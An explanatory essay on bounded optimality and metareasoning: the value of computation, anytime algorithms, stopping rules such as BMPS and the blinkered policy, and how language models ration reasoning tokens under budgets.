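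Running procedures in sequence becomes useful when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent receives a signal when it arrives. An agent that runs the first procedure and then the second has an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7 seconds. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

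Running the second procedure alone is also worth 0.25, because it finishes before the deadline half the time. Starting with the first procedure gives the agent a fallback answer for 5 seconds but delays the better answer by 2 seconds, and here the gain and the loss are equal. If the first procedure had a quality of 0.3, the sequence would be worth 0.30 and would beat any procedure run alone.

Running a worse procedure after a better one gains nothing, so the designer needs to consider only lists in order of increasing quality. Suppose that a list so far ends with procedure k, and adding procedure i would make it finish at time t. The addition raises the value by

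(qᵢ − qₖ) × P(the deadline falls after t)

In the example, the first procedure contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the second adds (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.09. The designer can use this formula to build the best list step by step, storing the best value found for each final procedure and finishing time. For 40 procedures with running times of 1, 2, ..., 40 seconds, this takes on the order of a million steps, while an exhaustive search would compare about a trillion ordered lists.

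### Anytime algorithms and the mail sorter

A list of increasingly good procedures is a simple anytime algorithm, meaning that it can give an answer whenever it is interrupted and gives better answers the longer it runs. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in 1988. Many chess programs work this way. They search one move ahead, then two, then three, and play the best move found so far when time runs out.

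A performance profile shows the quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of when it is interrupted. The profile of the first-then-second program is 0 for the first 2 seconds, 0.2 for the next 5 and 0.5 after that. If the deadline is uniformly distributed, the program's value is proportional to the area under this profile up to the last possible deadline. If one program's profile is never below another's, that program is at least as good for any distribution of deadlines.

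Russell and Subramanian applied these ideas to a simulated machine that reads postcodes and sends letters to bins. The deadline for each letter is the arrival of the next. Reading a postcode correctly is worth 1 and misreading it is worth 0. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin, which takes no time. It has 40 neural networks to choose from, and slower networks are more accurate. A network that runs for one second reads 59% of postcodes correctly, compared with 83% for two seconds and 99% for five.

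A simulation compared the best sequence of networks for sorting mail with the best single network, since an existing mail sorter used only one. Both did best when a letter arrived every 10 seconds on average. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7% more utility per second with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less regular, because a fast network can produce an answer in case the next letter comes early, and a slower one can improve that answer if the letter comes late. The simulation used an assumed accuracy curve, so the size of the gain would differ on a real machine.

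### Programs that only need a faster machine

A bounded-optimal program may stop being optimal when the hardware changes. If the machine in the three-procedure example were twice as fast, the third procedure alone would be worth 0.455 and the first-then-second program only 0.375. Results that hold for a single processor speed are of little use to people with other machines, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard.

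A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is some constant k such that l, on a machine k times as fast, does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. In the worst-case version, this has to hold in all sufficiently complex environments:

V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

Here kM is the faster machine and V* is a program's lowest value across environments of complexity n. The definition ignores constant factors in running times, as is usual in computer science, and algorithms that are optimal up to a constant factor are a special case. The definition is informative only if k is reasonably small, because a program that needs a machine a trillion times as fast can satisfy it and still be useless.

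The same approach yields a universal program, which can be built without knowing how time will matter. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, and keeps doubling the deadline. With the three procedures, it runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the first procedure for the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, and the third for the 8-second deadline. This works poorly on the original machine, because the third procedure finishes only after 11 seconds. If the deadline is uniform on 0 to 10 seconds, the universal program is worth 0.16 instead of 0.25. On a machine four times as fast, it has the first procedure's answer after 0.5 seconds and the third's after 2.75. Its answer at every moment is then at least as good as the one the first-then-second program would have on the original machine.

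To see why a factor of four is enough, suppose some program takes t seconds to answer on the original machine. The deadlines in the universal program's series double each time, so the first deadline of at least t seconds is less than 2t. The runs up to and including the one with that deadline take less than 4t seconds in total, so a machine four times as fast completes them in less than t. If the programs in the series are only asymptotically optimal, the required factor is four times their largest constant.

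The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, it runs until the signal comes. If each second of delay instead lowers the value of the answer, there is no signal, and Russell and Subramanian give the program an aspiration level: it stops once its answer is as good as the one that the best program for that rate of loss would give. Simon's stopping rule is thus part of a provably good design, although someone has to calculate the level in advance.

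### Objections and replies

Finding the bounded-optimal program can itself be intractable. Orton (2023), in *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives*, raises the same problem for optimal solutions in game theory and Bayesian decision theory. Das concedes that bounded optimality only moves the burden of rationality from the agent to the designer. He replies that the designer has to solve the problem only once, while a metalevel-rational agent must solve one for every decision. When no one can find the optimal program or prove that a program is optimal, he recommends the best program known for the task.

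Das applies this advice to economics too, arguing that an economist who models a trader should use the algorithm they would trust to trade for them. This answers the objection that models of bounded rationality are arbitrary, since the modeller cannot choose a foolish rule merely because it fits the data. But it also means that if someone invents a better trading algorithm, the recommended model of a human trader changes even though human traders have not.

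Someone must also choose the distribution of environments, because the optimal program depends on how likely each kind of problem is. Das gives the example of Mary, who sees 100 cases one after another, predicts a yes-or-no outcome for each and earns 1 for every correct prediction. Full Bayesian updating would take too much computation. She could use any of several standard learning algorithms, but none is clearly best across all the domains she might face, even if we fix her computing resources exactly.

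Das proposes using the set of problems that the agent would meet if deployed in the real world, and urges researchers to test algorithms on problems as realistic as possible. This is sensible advice, but the designer can still be wrong about what the agent will meet. The choice of problems also affects what counts as a failure. An agent that has to hold conversations, order food and book flights on one limited machine may be bounded optimal overall while doing worse at each task than a specialised program would. Some psychologists explain human errors in a similar way.

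The existing proofs cover only very simple agents. The theorem for the mail sorter identifies the best sequence of the available networks, but the chip might be able to run a better program. The theorem also treats each procedure as a black box, so no procedure can build on an earlier one's partial results, and it assumes that the agent's actions do not affect later episodes. Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that their agents were very simple and that strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve in a larger space of programs. They hoped that the asymptotic version would let designers combine good components into larger systems without starting each proof again. They also wrote that their claim that AI is the study of bounded optimality might or might not last.

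In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) still defended the idea and counted it as one of the two contributions from that period he was proudest of. He liked it mainly because it defines a problem that must have a solution, and because researchers can start with restricted machines and environments. He even said that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, because it concerns what the agent should do when the agent cannot calculate that. On his view, we can only ask which configuration would do best on average. That seems too strong, since an observer with more computing power can often tell which of two moves was better. Russell's argument supports the weaker claim that choosing the worse move does not necessarily mean the agent's program is at fault.

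### Training as a search for programs

A designer who starts without good procedures may be able to learn them. Russell and Subramanian considered a learning algorithm that finds, for each running time, a procedure whose quality is within ε of the best possible, and estimates that quality with an error of at most δ. With high probability, the program built from these procedures is worth at most ε + 2δ less than the bounded-optimal one. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the program they choose and underrate a better one.

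Training a neural network is a similar search. The network's structure and the hardware act as the architecture, each setting of the network's weights is a program, and training adjusts the weights to improve the score on a set of tasks. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) compares learning with universal search, a method that tries all possible programs and gives more time to those with shorter descriptions. In principle, universal search needs no training, because it can search for a better solver and then use it on the task. But each additional bit in the solver's description can double the time this takes, so a solver with a 100-bit description could slow the search by a factor of about 10³⁰. Learning spreads the computation used for the search over many later tasks.

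*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites bounded optimality in describing agents that keep programs, learned parameters and unfinished computations for later use. It measures how much this stored state helps with a task by the length of the shortest extra input the agent needs to reach a required performance with a fixed amount of work. For example, an agent that has already learned to evaluate chess positions may need less input to play well with the same amount of work.

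Neither work shows that training finds the best program for a machine. Russell and Subramanian's bound applies only if the learning algorithm comes close to the best procedure for each running time, and the methods used to train large networks are not guaranteed to do this. The training tasks also stand in for the distribution of environments, so Das's question about who chooses the distribution applies to them too.

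A trained model can still vary how much work it does on each problem. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, notes that agents built on such models continually decide how much computation, money and human attention to use in choosing an action. He suggests judging their decisions relative to the information, time and resources they had. This means evaluating single decisions, which bounded optimality was meant to avoid, but someone supervising an agent cannot always wait for its average score.

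## When is it worth thinking longer?

A limited agent can often improve its choice by computing for longer, but it loses some utility by delaying. Even an agent with an anytime algorithm, which it can interrupt at any point, needs a rule for when to stop. Metareasoning means deciding which computations to run and when to stop and act. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the final decision from a computation, minus the utility lost to the delay.

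J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed the idea in 1968, and Good wanted to use it to control search in chess, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman defined an "expected value of computation" in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989) and applied their techniques in medicine. Around the same time, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory and tested it on a program that plays Othello.

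### The value of one computation

Suppose an agent can take option A, worth 5, or option B, worth 0 or 8 with equal probability. The agent already has all the facts that determine B's value, but has not worked it out. If it acts now, it takes A, because B is worth only 4 on average. If it computes B's value first, it takes B when the answer is 8 and A when the answer is 0, for an expected result of ½ × 8 + ½ × 5 = 6.5. The computation improves the result by 1.5, so it pays if it costs less than that. For a single computation followed by action,

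value of computation = E[value of the best option afterwards] − value of the best option now − cost

A computation is useful only if its result could change the choice. If A were worth 8 or more, the agent would take A whatever it learned about B, so even a quick computation of B's value would be wasted. The improvement from computing B's value is largest, at 2, when A is worth 4 and the two options are tied on average. It falls to 0.5 when A is worth 7. It is also 0.5 when A is worth 1, because the agent would then take B by default and would rarely lose much.

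The same formula applies to Savage's bet on a digit of π. If the ticket for the €10 prize costs €1, an agent that does not know the digit expects to gain nothing by buying it. An agent that knew the digit would buy the ticket only if it would win, and so would gain 0.1 × €9 = €0.90 on average. Computing the digit costs €1,000, so the value of the computation is €0.90 − €1,000 = −€999.10.

### Computations that only help as part of a plan

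Now let B be the sum of two unknown parts, each worth 0 or 3 with equal probability, while A is still worth 5. The agent can compute each part separately, losing c in value each time. B is worth 4.5 on average if the first part is 3, and 1.5 if it is 0. The agent prefers A in both cases, so one computation cannot change its choice. An agent that considers only whether one more computation is worth c will therefore stop immediately, however small c is.

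The agent could do better by planning ahead. If the first part is 0, it should stop and take A. If the first part is 3, it should compute the second part and take B only if that is also 3. Both parts are 3 a quarter of the time, and B then yields 6 instead of 5, so the plan gains 0.25 on average before deducting c for each computation. The agent always does the first computation and does the second half the time, so the average deduction is 1.5c, and the plan is worthwhile when c is below 1/6. Always computing both parts would raise the deduction to 2c and be worthwhile only when c is below 1/8.

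For this reason, Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement from performing it *and continuing optimally*, minus the expected cost of all the computations involved. The first computation in this example is worth 0.25 − 1.5c. Because the full definition requires the agent to consider every way it might continue, Russell and Wefald used the simpler calculation, called the myopic approximation, which treats the next computation as the last.

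In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues describe a case where the approximation could be dangerous. An emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and can first run slow weather simulations. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado devastates costs 20. The manager initially gives each city a 10% chance of heavy damage, so leaving people there has an expected cost of 2 and evacuation is the default. In their model, one reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5%. The expected cost of staying is then 1, the same as evacuating, so there is no gain yet. A second reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 3.3% and the expected cost to 0.67. Running two simulations saves about 0.29 per city on average, although the myopic value of the first is zero.

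The myopic rule can stop too early but never too late. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the rule continues, the optimal policy does too, though possibly with a different computation. The rule is optimal if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. It fails when the agent needs several results before it would change its choice.

### Thinking as a Markov decision process

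The planning in the two-part example has the same structure as planning in the outside world. Hay and colleagues therefore describe deliberation as an MDP. Its states are the agent's possible belief states, its actions are computations, and the transition probabilities come from how likely the agent thinks each result is. One further action, stopping, ends the process, and the agent takes the option that looks best. Each computation has a reward of −c, and stopping has a reward equal to the expected value of the chosen option. The value of a belief state b is then

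V(b) = max { value of the best option given b, max over computations of [ −c + E V(b′) ] }

where b′ is the belief state after the computation. We can solve the two-part example by starting from the end and working backwards. If each computation costs 0.1, the results are as follows.

| What the agent knows about B | Acting now | Computing another part | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5.1 | Compute |
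| One part is 3 | 5 | 5.4 | Compute |
| One part is 0 | 5 | 4.9 | Stop |

This works only for small problems. Suppose an agent can simulate each of five options, each simulation results in success or failure, and the agent can run at most 24 simulations in total. The agent then has about 130 million possible belief states, one for each combination of success and failure counts across the options. With 25 options, it has more than 10¹⁹.

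Even when we cannot compute the optimal policy, we can bound how much computation it uses. Hay and colleagues proved that its expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. An optimal agent therefore stops eventually with probability 1. The value of perfect information is the improvement from learning everything relevant for free, which is 0.25 in the two-part example. At a cost of 0.1 per computation, the bound is 2.5 computations, while the best plan uses 1.5 on average.

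But there may be no limit on how long a particular deliberation lasts. Hay and colleagues give the example of a choice between one option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. If each simulation reduces the agent's utility by, say, 0.006, the agent should simulate the uncertain option until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. After two simulations, the numbers are equal again with probability 4/9. (The paper gives 1/3, but a success then a failure, and a failure then a success, each have probability 2/9.) The chance of still being undecided after 20 simulations is about 0.0003. In an unlucky case, the agent can lose more utility by deliberating than the decision is worth. It still has no reason to stop, because it cannot recover the utility it has already lost.

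### Why choosing simulations is not a bandit problem

Programs that play Go often evaluate a move by simulating many games that start with it. This method, called Monte Carlo tree search, needs a rule for choosing which move to simulate next. A widely used rule called UCT comes from the theory of bandit problems, where a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull provides information but also wins or loses money, so the gambler has to balance learning about the machines against playing the one that seems best.

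Hay and colleagues argue that the bandit model is wrong for simulations. Simulating a bad move takes a Go program about as much computing time as simulating a good one, a simulated loss does no other harm, and only the final choice affects the result. Statisticians call this a selection problem, and the usual example is testing samples from several batches of a product before choosing one batch. Bandit rules assign too few simulations to options that currently look bad, even when more simulation might show that one of them is the best. They also don't specify when to stop, because they are meant for an endless series of pulls.

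The two problems also have different solutions. In a standard bandit problem with independent machines and discounted rewards, the gambler can compute a score for each machine from that machine's record alone and always play the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that no such scores exist in general for selection problems. In their example, option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third option has a known value. The agent can learn the exact value of option 1 or 2, but each examination subtracts 0.2 from its result. If the third option is worth 0, the agent should examine option 1 first, which gives an expected net result of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with option 2. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should start with option 2, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with option 1. The best option to examine first therefore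 depends on the third option's value, even though that value provides no information about the other two.

The optimal policy is usually too hard to compute, so Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" policy. An agent using it considers any number of further computations but assumes they will all concern the same option. In the two-part example, the agent finds the best plan because both computations concern B. The agent can also solve a separate small problem for each option, so the work grows in proportion to the number of options.

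They tested this policy on simulated choices among 25 options with unknown success rates, and it lost less than any alternative they tried. The myopic policy soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, and after that, simulations that took less computation did not help it. The bandit rule UCB1 chose its simulations poorly even with a good stopping rule.

The Go experiments used a modified version of Pachi, a strong program, on a small 9 × 9 board. The modified version estimated the value of information when choosing which first move to simulate, and used UCT for the moves after it. When no simulation seemed worth running, it stopped and saved the rest of its budget for later moves. It won 64% of 1,000 games against the UCT version when both had 10,000 simulations per move. Its advantage was smaller with very large budgets, when extra simulations add little, and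 with very small ones, when stopping early leads to bad moves. These results support the selection approach, but they do not separate the effect of choosing better simulations from that of stopping at better times. The experimenters also tuned the stopping threshold on games of the same kind.

### Learning which computations to run

The blinkered policy assumes that each computation gives information about only one option. This is often false in planning, where learning about one road changes the estimated value of every route that uses it. Callaway and colleagues developed a more general method, Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS), which learns from practice how to estimate the value of a computation.

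BMPS relies on the fact that the improvement from a computation and the best continuation lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The myopic value of information, VOI₁, assumes that the agent will stop after this computation, so it is usually too low. The value of perfect information, VPI, assumes that the agent will learn everything, so it is usually too high. A third quantity, VPI_sub, assumes that the agent will learn everything relevant to the options this computation concerns. The method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mixture:

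w₁ · VOI₁ + w₂ · VPI + w₃ · VPI_sub − w₄ · cost

The first three weights are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The weight w₄ is at least 1, to allow for the cost of later computations. At each step, the agent runs the computation with the highest estimate, or stops if no estimate is positive.

In the two-part example, VOI₁ is 0 at the start and VPI is 0.25. If w₂ = 1, w₄ = 1.5 and the other weights are 0, the estimate is 0.25 − 1.5c, which is exact. If the first part is 3, the estimate becomes 0.5 − 1.5c and the agent continues. If the first part is 0, no further information would change the agent's choice, so the estimate is negative and it stops. The agent can derive the whole plan from two numbers without examining the later belief states.

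In general, nobody knows the right weights in advance, so BMPS finds them by trial. It picks a set of weights, runs the resulting policy on many simulated problems and records the average score minus a penalty for computation. It then chooses the next weights to try using Bayesian optimisation, a method that predicts the scores of untried weights from those already tested. Because the first three weights sum to 1, it searches over only three free numbers.

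Callaway and colleagues compared BMPS with other methods on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, the agent predicts a yes-or-no outcome, earning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, and can gather up to 29 pieces of evidence first. BMPS scored at most 5.2% less than the optimal policy at any cost of computation, and on average 20.3% more than the myopic rule. The next problem was a choice among two to five options with unknown success rates. In the last, the agent planned a path through a branching tree and could pay to reveal the reward at each point, which was either 1 or −1. The average scores for these two problems were:

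| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a path (per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for large trees |
| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| As much computation as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

On trees small enough to solve exactly, BMPS reached 98.4% of the optimal score. The blinkered policy did slightly better than BMPS at choosing an option, where its assumption about computations holds. For the planning problem, Callaway and colleagues had to extend it to computations that affect several paths, and it did worse than BMPS. The agent in the last row kept thinking until it had revealed every reward. It found the best path, but revealing the rewards took far more off its score than the path added.

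BMPS has two important limitations. The time needed to calculate the exact value of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities, so large problems need approximations. BMPS also assumes that the agent has an exact model of its own computations, including the time and other resources they use and how likely each result is.

### Doesn't deciding how long to think also take thought?

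In the two-part example, an agent that works out the best plan from scratch may do more arithmetic than it takes to add up the two parts. In that case, it would have been better off just computing B. The agent could first decide whether to plan, but that decision also takes computation, which is the regress Conlisk described.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether the regress makes it inconsistent to model a limited agent as choosing the best decision procedure. In his example, a person can take either $100 or f(1), which is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The definition of f determines the right choice, but the person can't tell which it is. The model therefore has to include their uncertainty and their options for reducing it, such as running a calculation. They may also be unsure how long the calculation will take, so the model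 should include that too, then further options such as buying a book of algorithms, and each addition seems to require another.

Lipman proved that this process ends in a model that contains every option the agent has for resolving its uncertainty, and all its uncertainty about those options. Repeating the step once for every whole number is generally not enough, because a procedure can combine computations from all of these levels and so belong to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the sequence through the infinite ordinal numbers until it stops growing. The proof also requires a limit, which may be infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can learn about from one computation, because otherwise there would always be more new computations than the model could describe.

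The economist constructs the model, and the agent takes the option it *perceives* as best without having to think through this sequence. The result therefore supports the consistency of a certain kind of economic model, but it does not help anyone decide how long to think. Lipman allows the agent's perceptions to be completely wrong, and the proof does not specify where they come from.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such models describe a limited agent's situation. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022), he points out that each additional level of deliberation is much harder to solve than the last and soon brings little benefit. He also rejects Jon Elster's suggestion that the agent should stop at some level and satisfice, because satisficing needs an aspiration level, a rule for adjusting it and an order of search, and the agent could deliberate about each.

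Thorstad proposes judging actions, deliberation and decisions about deliberation separately. He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would take more effort than it saves, so someone can be right to have a policy of not checking and still give a wrong answer. On this view, an agent can sensibly start thinking without first justifying its decision to think. But we still need to know which policies for thinking are good.

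A practical reply to the regress is to prepare such a policy beforehand. Furcy (1999), summarizing Russell and Wefald's book *Do the right thing*, notes that they already stressed compilation, which means working out the results of lengthy reasoning in advance and storing them in a form the agent can use quickly. BMPS does this by learning weights in training, after which the agent only needs to calculate a few quantities before each computation. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a similar approach in which researchers trained language models with a penalty for the length of their reasoning.

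Callaway and colleagues tested whether the remaining overhead matters in the tornado problem. The manager had 24 hours, 10 or 30 cities to consider, and simulations that took between 15 minutes and 16 hours each. Choosing the next simulation with BMPS took about 1 to 3 milliseconds. Even when they assumed it took 3.6 seconds, the manager had time for at most one fewer simulation and still made better decisions than by dividing the simulations evenly among the cities. In further tests, BMPS stayed useful as long as running a simulation took much longer than choosing it.

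These figures exclude training time. For the problem of choosing an option, training and selecting the weights took 35,000 simulated episodes, and the resulting policy earned about 0.05 more per decision than the myopic rule. With a penalty of 0.001 per training episode, the policy's gains would offset the training after about 650 decisions. Someone also has to decide how much to train, so the regress does not disappear entirely, but they make that decision only once.

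An agent that meets an unfamiliar problem only once cannot spread the computation this way. It has to split a limited budget between planning how to solve the problem and solving it. Horvitz and Breese (2021) call this the metareasoning-partition problem in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, a report originally written in 1990. A policy trained on other problems may help the agent choose this split, but the policy's estimates can be badly wrong if the new problem is unlike its training problems.

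## How well do AI models ration their own computation?

A language model faces the metareasoning problem whenever it answers a question. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in a standard network each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, however hard the question is. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer questions, as opposed to the computation used to train it. To use more of it on harder questions, a model must either do more computation on some tokens than on others or write more tokens.

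### How a network can vary its effort

Alex Graves tried the first approach in 2016 with adaptive computation time. His recurrent networks, which update an internal state for each item they read, could repeat the update several times before moving on. After each repetition, a halting unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network moves on when these numbers add up to about 1. Suppose they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The total passes 1 at the third step, so the network stops there and averages its three states with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and the remaining 0.2. The ponder cost is the number of steps plus that remainder, here 3.2, and training minimises

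error + τ × ponder cost

where τ is the price of a step. The formula includes the remainder because the number of steps changes in jumps, while training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Graves had to set τ himself, and his results were sensitive to it.

A network with early exits can produce an answer after any of several layers, and it stops at the first one where its confidence passes a threshold. Mixture-of-depths, which David Raposo and colleagues introduced in 2024, sets the total amount of computation in advance. A small router scores the tokens at a layer, and a set number with the highest scores go through the layer's full computation while the rest skip it.

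Reasoning models vary their computation mostly by changing how much they write. A model can reason at greater length before it answers, draw several answers in parallel and select one, or search by scoring partial solutions and extending only the promising ones. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, and a checker always recognises a right answer, then k samples succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.3, four samples succeed with probability 0.76. Selecting by majority vote is less reliable. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among three samples is right only 35% of the time.

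Charlie Snell and colleagues argued in 2024 that the best way to use computation on a question depends on how hard the question is for the model. They sorted mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and chose the best method for each level. Repeatedly revising one answer worked well on easy problems, harder problems also needed some parallel attempts, and no method helped much on the hardest. This "compute-optimal" policy matched the usual method of drawing many samples and keeping the best-scored one, with as little as a quarter of the computation. But they did not count the computation needed to estimate difficulty, so the policy's real advantage was smaller.

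### When more reasoning stops helping

Models often keep reasoning after they could have answered. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) limited Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to 4,000 tokens on each of a set of graduate-level science questions. The model hit the limit on 96% of them. When the researchers stopped its reasoning there and prompted it for an answer, accuracy rose by 56 percentage points. Guessing among four options would explain at most 24 of those points, so the model could already have answered many of the questions correctly.

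Extra reasoning can also make answers worse. Aryo Gema and colleagues reported in 2025 that some models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer about simple counting questions that contained irrelevant details. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) found that the small model Phi-2 did better in mathematics and chemistry when it reasoned first, but seemed to do better in US history and macroeconomics when it answered at once.

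### Splitting six units between two problems

Rationing becomes harder when several problems share one budget, because computation used on one is unavailable for the others. Suppose a model has 6 units of computation for two problems. It solves problem A with probability 0.9 if it uses 2 units, and more units do not help. It solves problem B with probability 0.1 if it uses 2 or 3 units and 0.6 if it uses 4.

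Splitting the 6 units equally between problems A and B gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 expected successes. The best split gives 2 units to A and 4 to B, for 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. A model that starts with B and never switches to A could use all 6 units on B, for only 0.6 expected successes.

Always giving computation to the problem with the largest immediate gain doesn't always produce the best allocation. If we add a problem C that the model solves with probability 0.2 at 2 units, an allocator that hands out two units at a time chooses C after A, because C's gain of 0.2 exceeds B's first gain of 0.1. It ends up with 2 units on each problem and 1.2 expected successes, while the best allocation still yields 1.5. The myopic rule for choosing computations fails in the same way, because it misses any benefit that takes more than one step to reach.

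### Training a model to stop

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths turned the value of computation into a training reward. For a question x with correct answer y, a chain of reasoning z earns

log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ log(length of z)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer, and the last penalizes length. The model writes four reasoning chains for each question, and the procedure trains it to imitate the one with the highest reward among those that reach the right answer.

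The second term is the same for all four chains, so the choice depends only on the final probability and the length. With γ = 0.1, as in the paper, the length penalty is 0.14 larger for a chain of 200 tokens than for one of 50. On an easy question, the longer chain might raise the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, which adds only 0.05, so the short chain scores higher. On a hard question, it might raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.8, which adds 0.98, so the long chain scores higher. The model can therefore learn to write more on harder questions without calculating the value of a computation.

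In tests on three small models from 2023 and 2024, this training matched the accuracy of STaR, a similar method that selects chains only for correctness, with 20% to 27% fewer tokens. Mistral-7B also varied the length of its reasoning more with the difficulty of the question. It averaged 32 tokens on easy questions and 125 on hard ones, compared with 98 and 149 after STaR.

Developers also limit length directly, either by subtracting a penalty from the reward or by cutting off every training answer at a fixed number of tokens. Zavidnyi and colleagues studied what such a cap does. In their main experiments, the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and each earns 1 if it is finished and correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. An answer that would have been correct at 12,000 tokens earns nothing under a cap of 8,000, so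 training favours short reasoning. They tested several variants of this training on AIME, an American mathematics competition, with these accuracies:

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 79% |
| Cap of 8,000 tokens | 50% | 57% |
| Cap, with a penalty for nearing it | 44% | 50% |
| Cap, with easier training problems | 21% | 72% |
| Cap, with a strong pull towards the original model | 32% | 70% |
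| Cap, with a forced final answer at the cutoff | 7% | 77% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about 10 points. Training with a plain cap made the model much better within 8,000 tokens and much worse with a large budget. Even when allowed 64,000 tokens, models trained this way wrote only about 6,200 on average, while the original model wrote about 27,300. Making a similar model continue did not restore its lost accuracy. When the researchers removed its answer and added the word "Wait", up to four times, its accuracy at the 64,000-token limit rose by 0 to 5 points, depending on the task.

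The trained model resembles the best program for a single deadline in Russell and Subramanian's example, because both may be poor choices when the limit changes. The loss in performance is small on tasks that need less reasoning. On the science questions, a model trained with the 8,000-token cap wrote 59% fewer tokens than the original and lost only 2 points at the largest budget. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training with several caps, or telling the model how much computation it has. Some developers already let users set the reasoning effort, but then the user makes part of the decision about how much computation to use.

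ROI-Reasoning, a method by Muyang Zhao, Qi Qi and Hao Sun, trains a model on sets of problems that share one limit on computation. The model learns to solve some problems and skip others to get the best total result within the limit. According to *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the model still has to take the problems in a fixed order.

### Stopping rules with an error guarantee

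An external system can also stop a model's reasoning. In *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), the system repeatedly checks how confident the model would be if it had to answer now. It stops the reasoning when confidence reaches an upper threshold, because the answer is probably right. It also stops when confidence falls below a lower threshold, because the problem looks hopeless. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, so confidence has to keep growing for the reasoning to continue.

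The user sets the thresholds indirectly by choosing a tolerable error rate ε. For the upper threshold, this is the share of all problems on which the system stops there with a wrong answer. The system tries many thresholds on problems with known answers and adds a safety margin to each observed error rate. Among the thresholds that stay within ε, it picks the one that wastes the least reasoning. The guarantee is

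P(true error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted chance of having drawn a misleading set of test problems. A simple margin, from Hoeffding's inequality, is √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) for n problems. With 50 problems and δ = 0.1 it is about 0.15. A user who tolerates 20% errors could then accept a threshold only if it caused at most two errors in the 50 problems.

Wang and colleagues randomly divided about 1,000 AIME problems 40 times, each time calibrating Qwen3-8B's thresholds on 50 problems and testing them on others. Thresholds chosen without a margin often led to error rates above the tolerated level, while those with a margin kept errors below it. The lower threshold saved the most computation when many problems were too hard for the model, because its confidence on them often didn't reach the upper threshold.

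The guarantee assumes that new problems resemble the calibration problems, and that error rates rise or fall steadily as a threshold moves. The lower threshold controlled errors less well when the new problems needed longer reasoning than the calibration ones. The rule also treats each problem separately, so it might stop work on B at 2 units because confidence is low, even when 2 more units are available and have no better use.

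### Exams with visible point values

Fan and colleagues tested whether models can divide a token budget themselves. They gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model saw all the questions and their point values, had one budget for the whole exam, and could answer in any order or skip questions. The models were five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, Flash and Pro.

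The models mostly worked through the questions in the order listed. Across all the exams, the correlation between a question's position in the list and when the models worked on it was 0.68, where 1 would mean strictly following the list. The models also used fewer tokens on later questions, especially in long exams. The five open models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in 5-question exams but only 40% in 20-question exams. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on about five questions whether the exam had 10 or 20.

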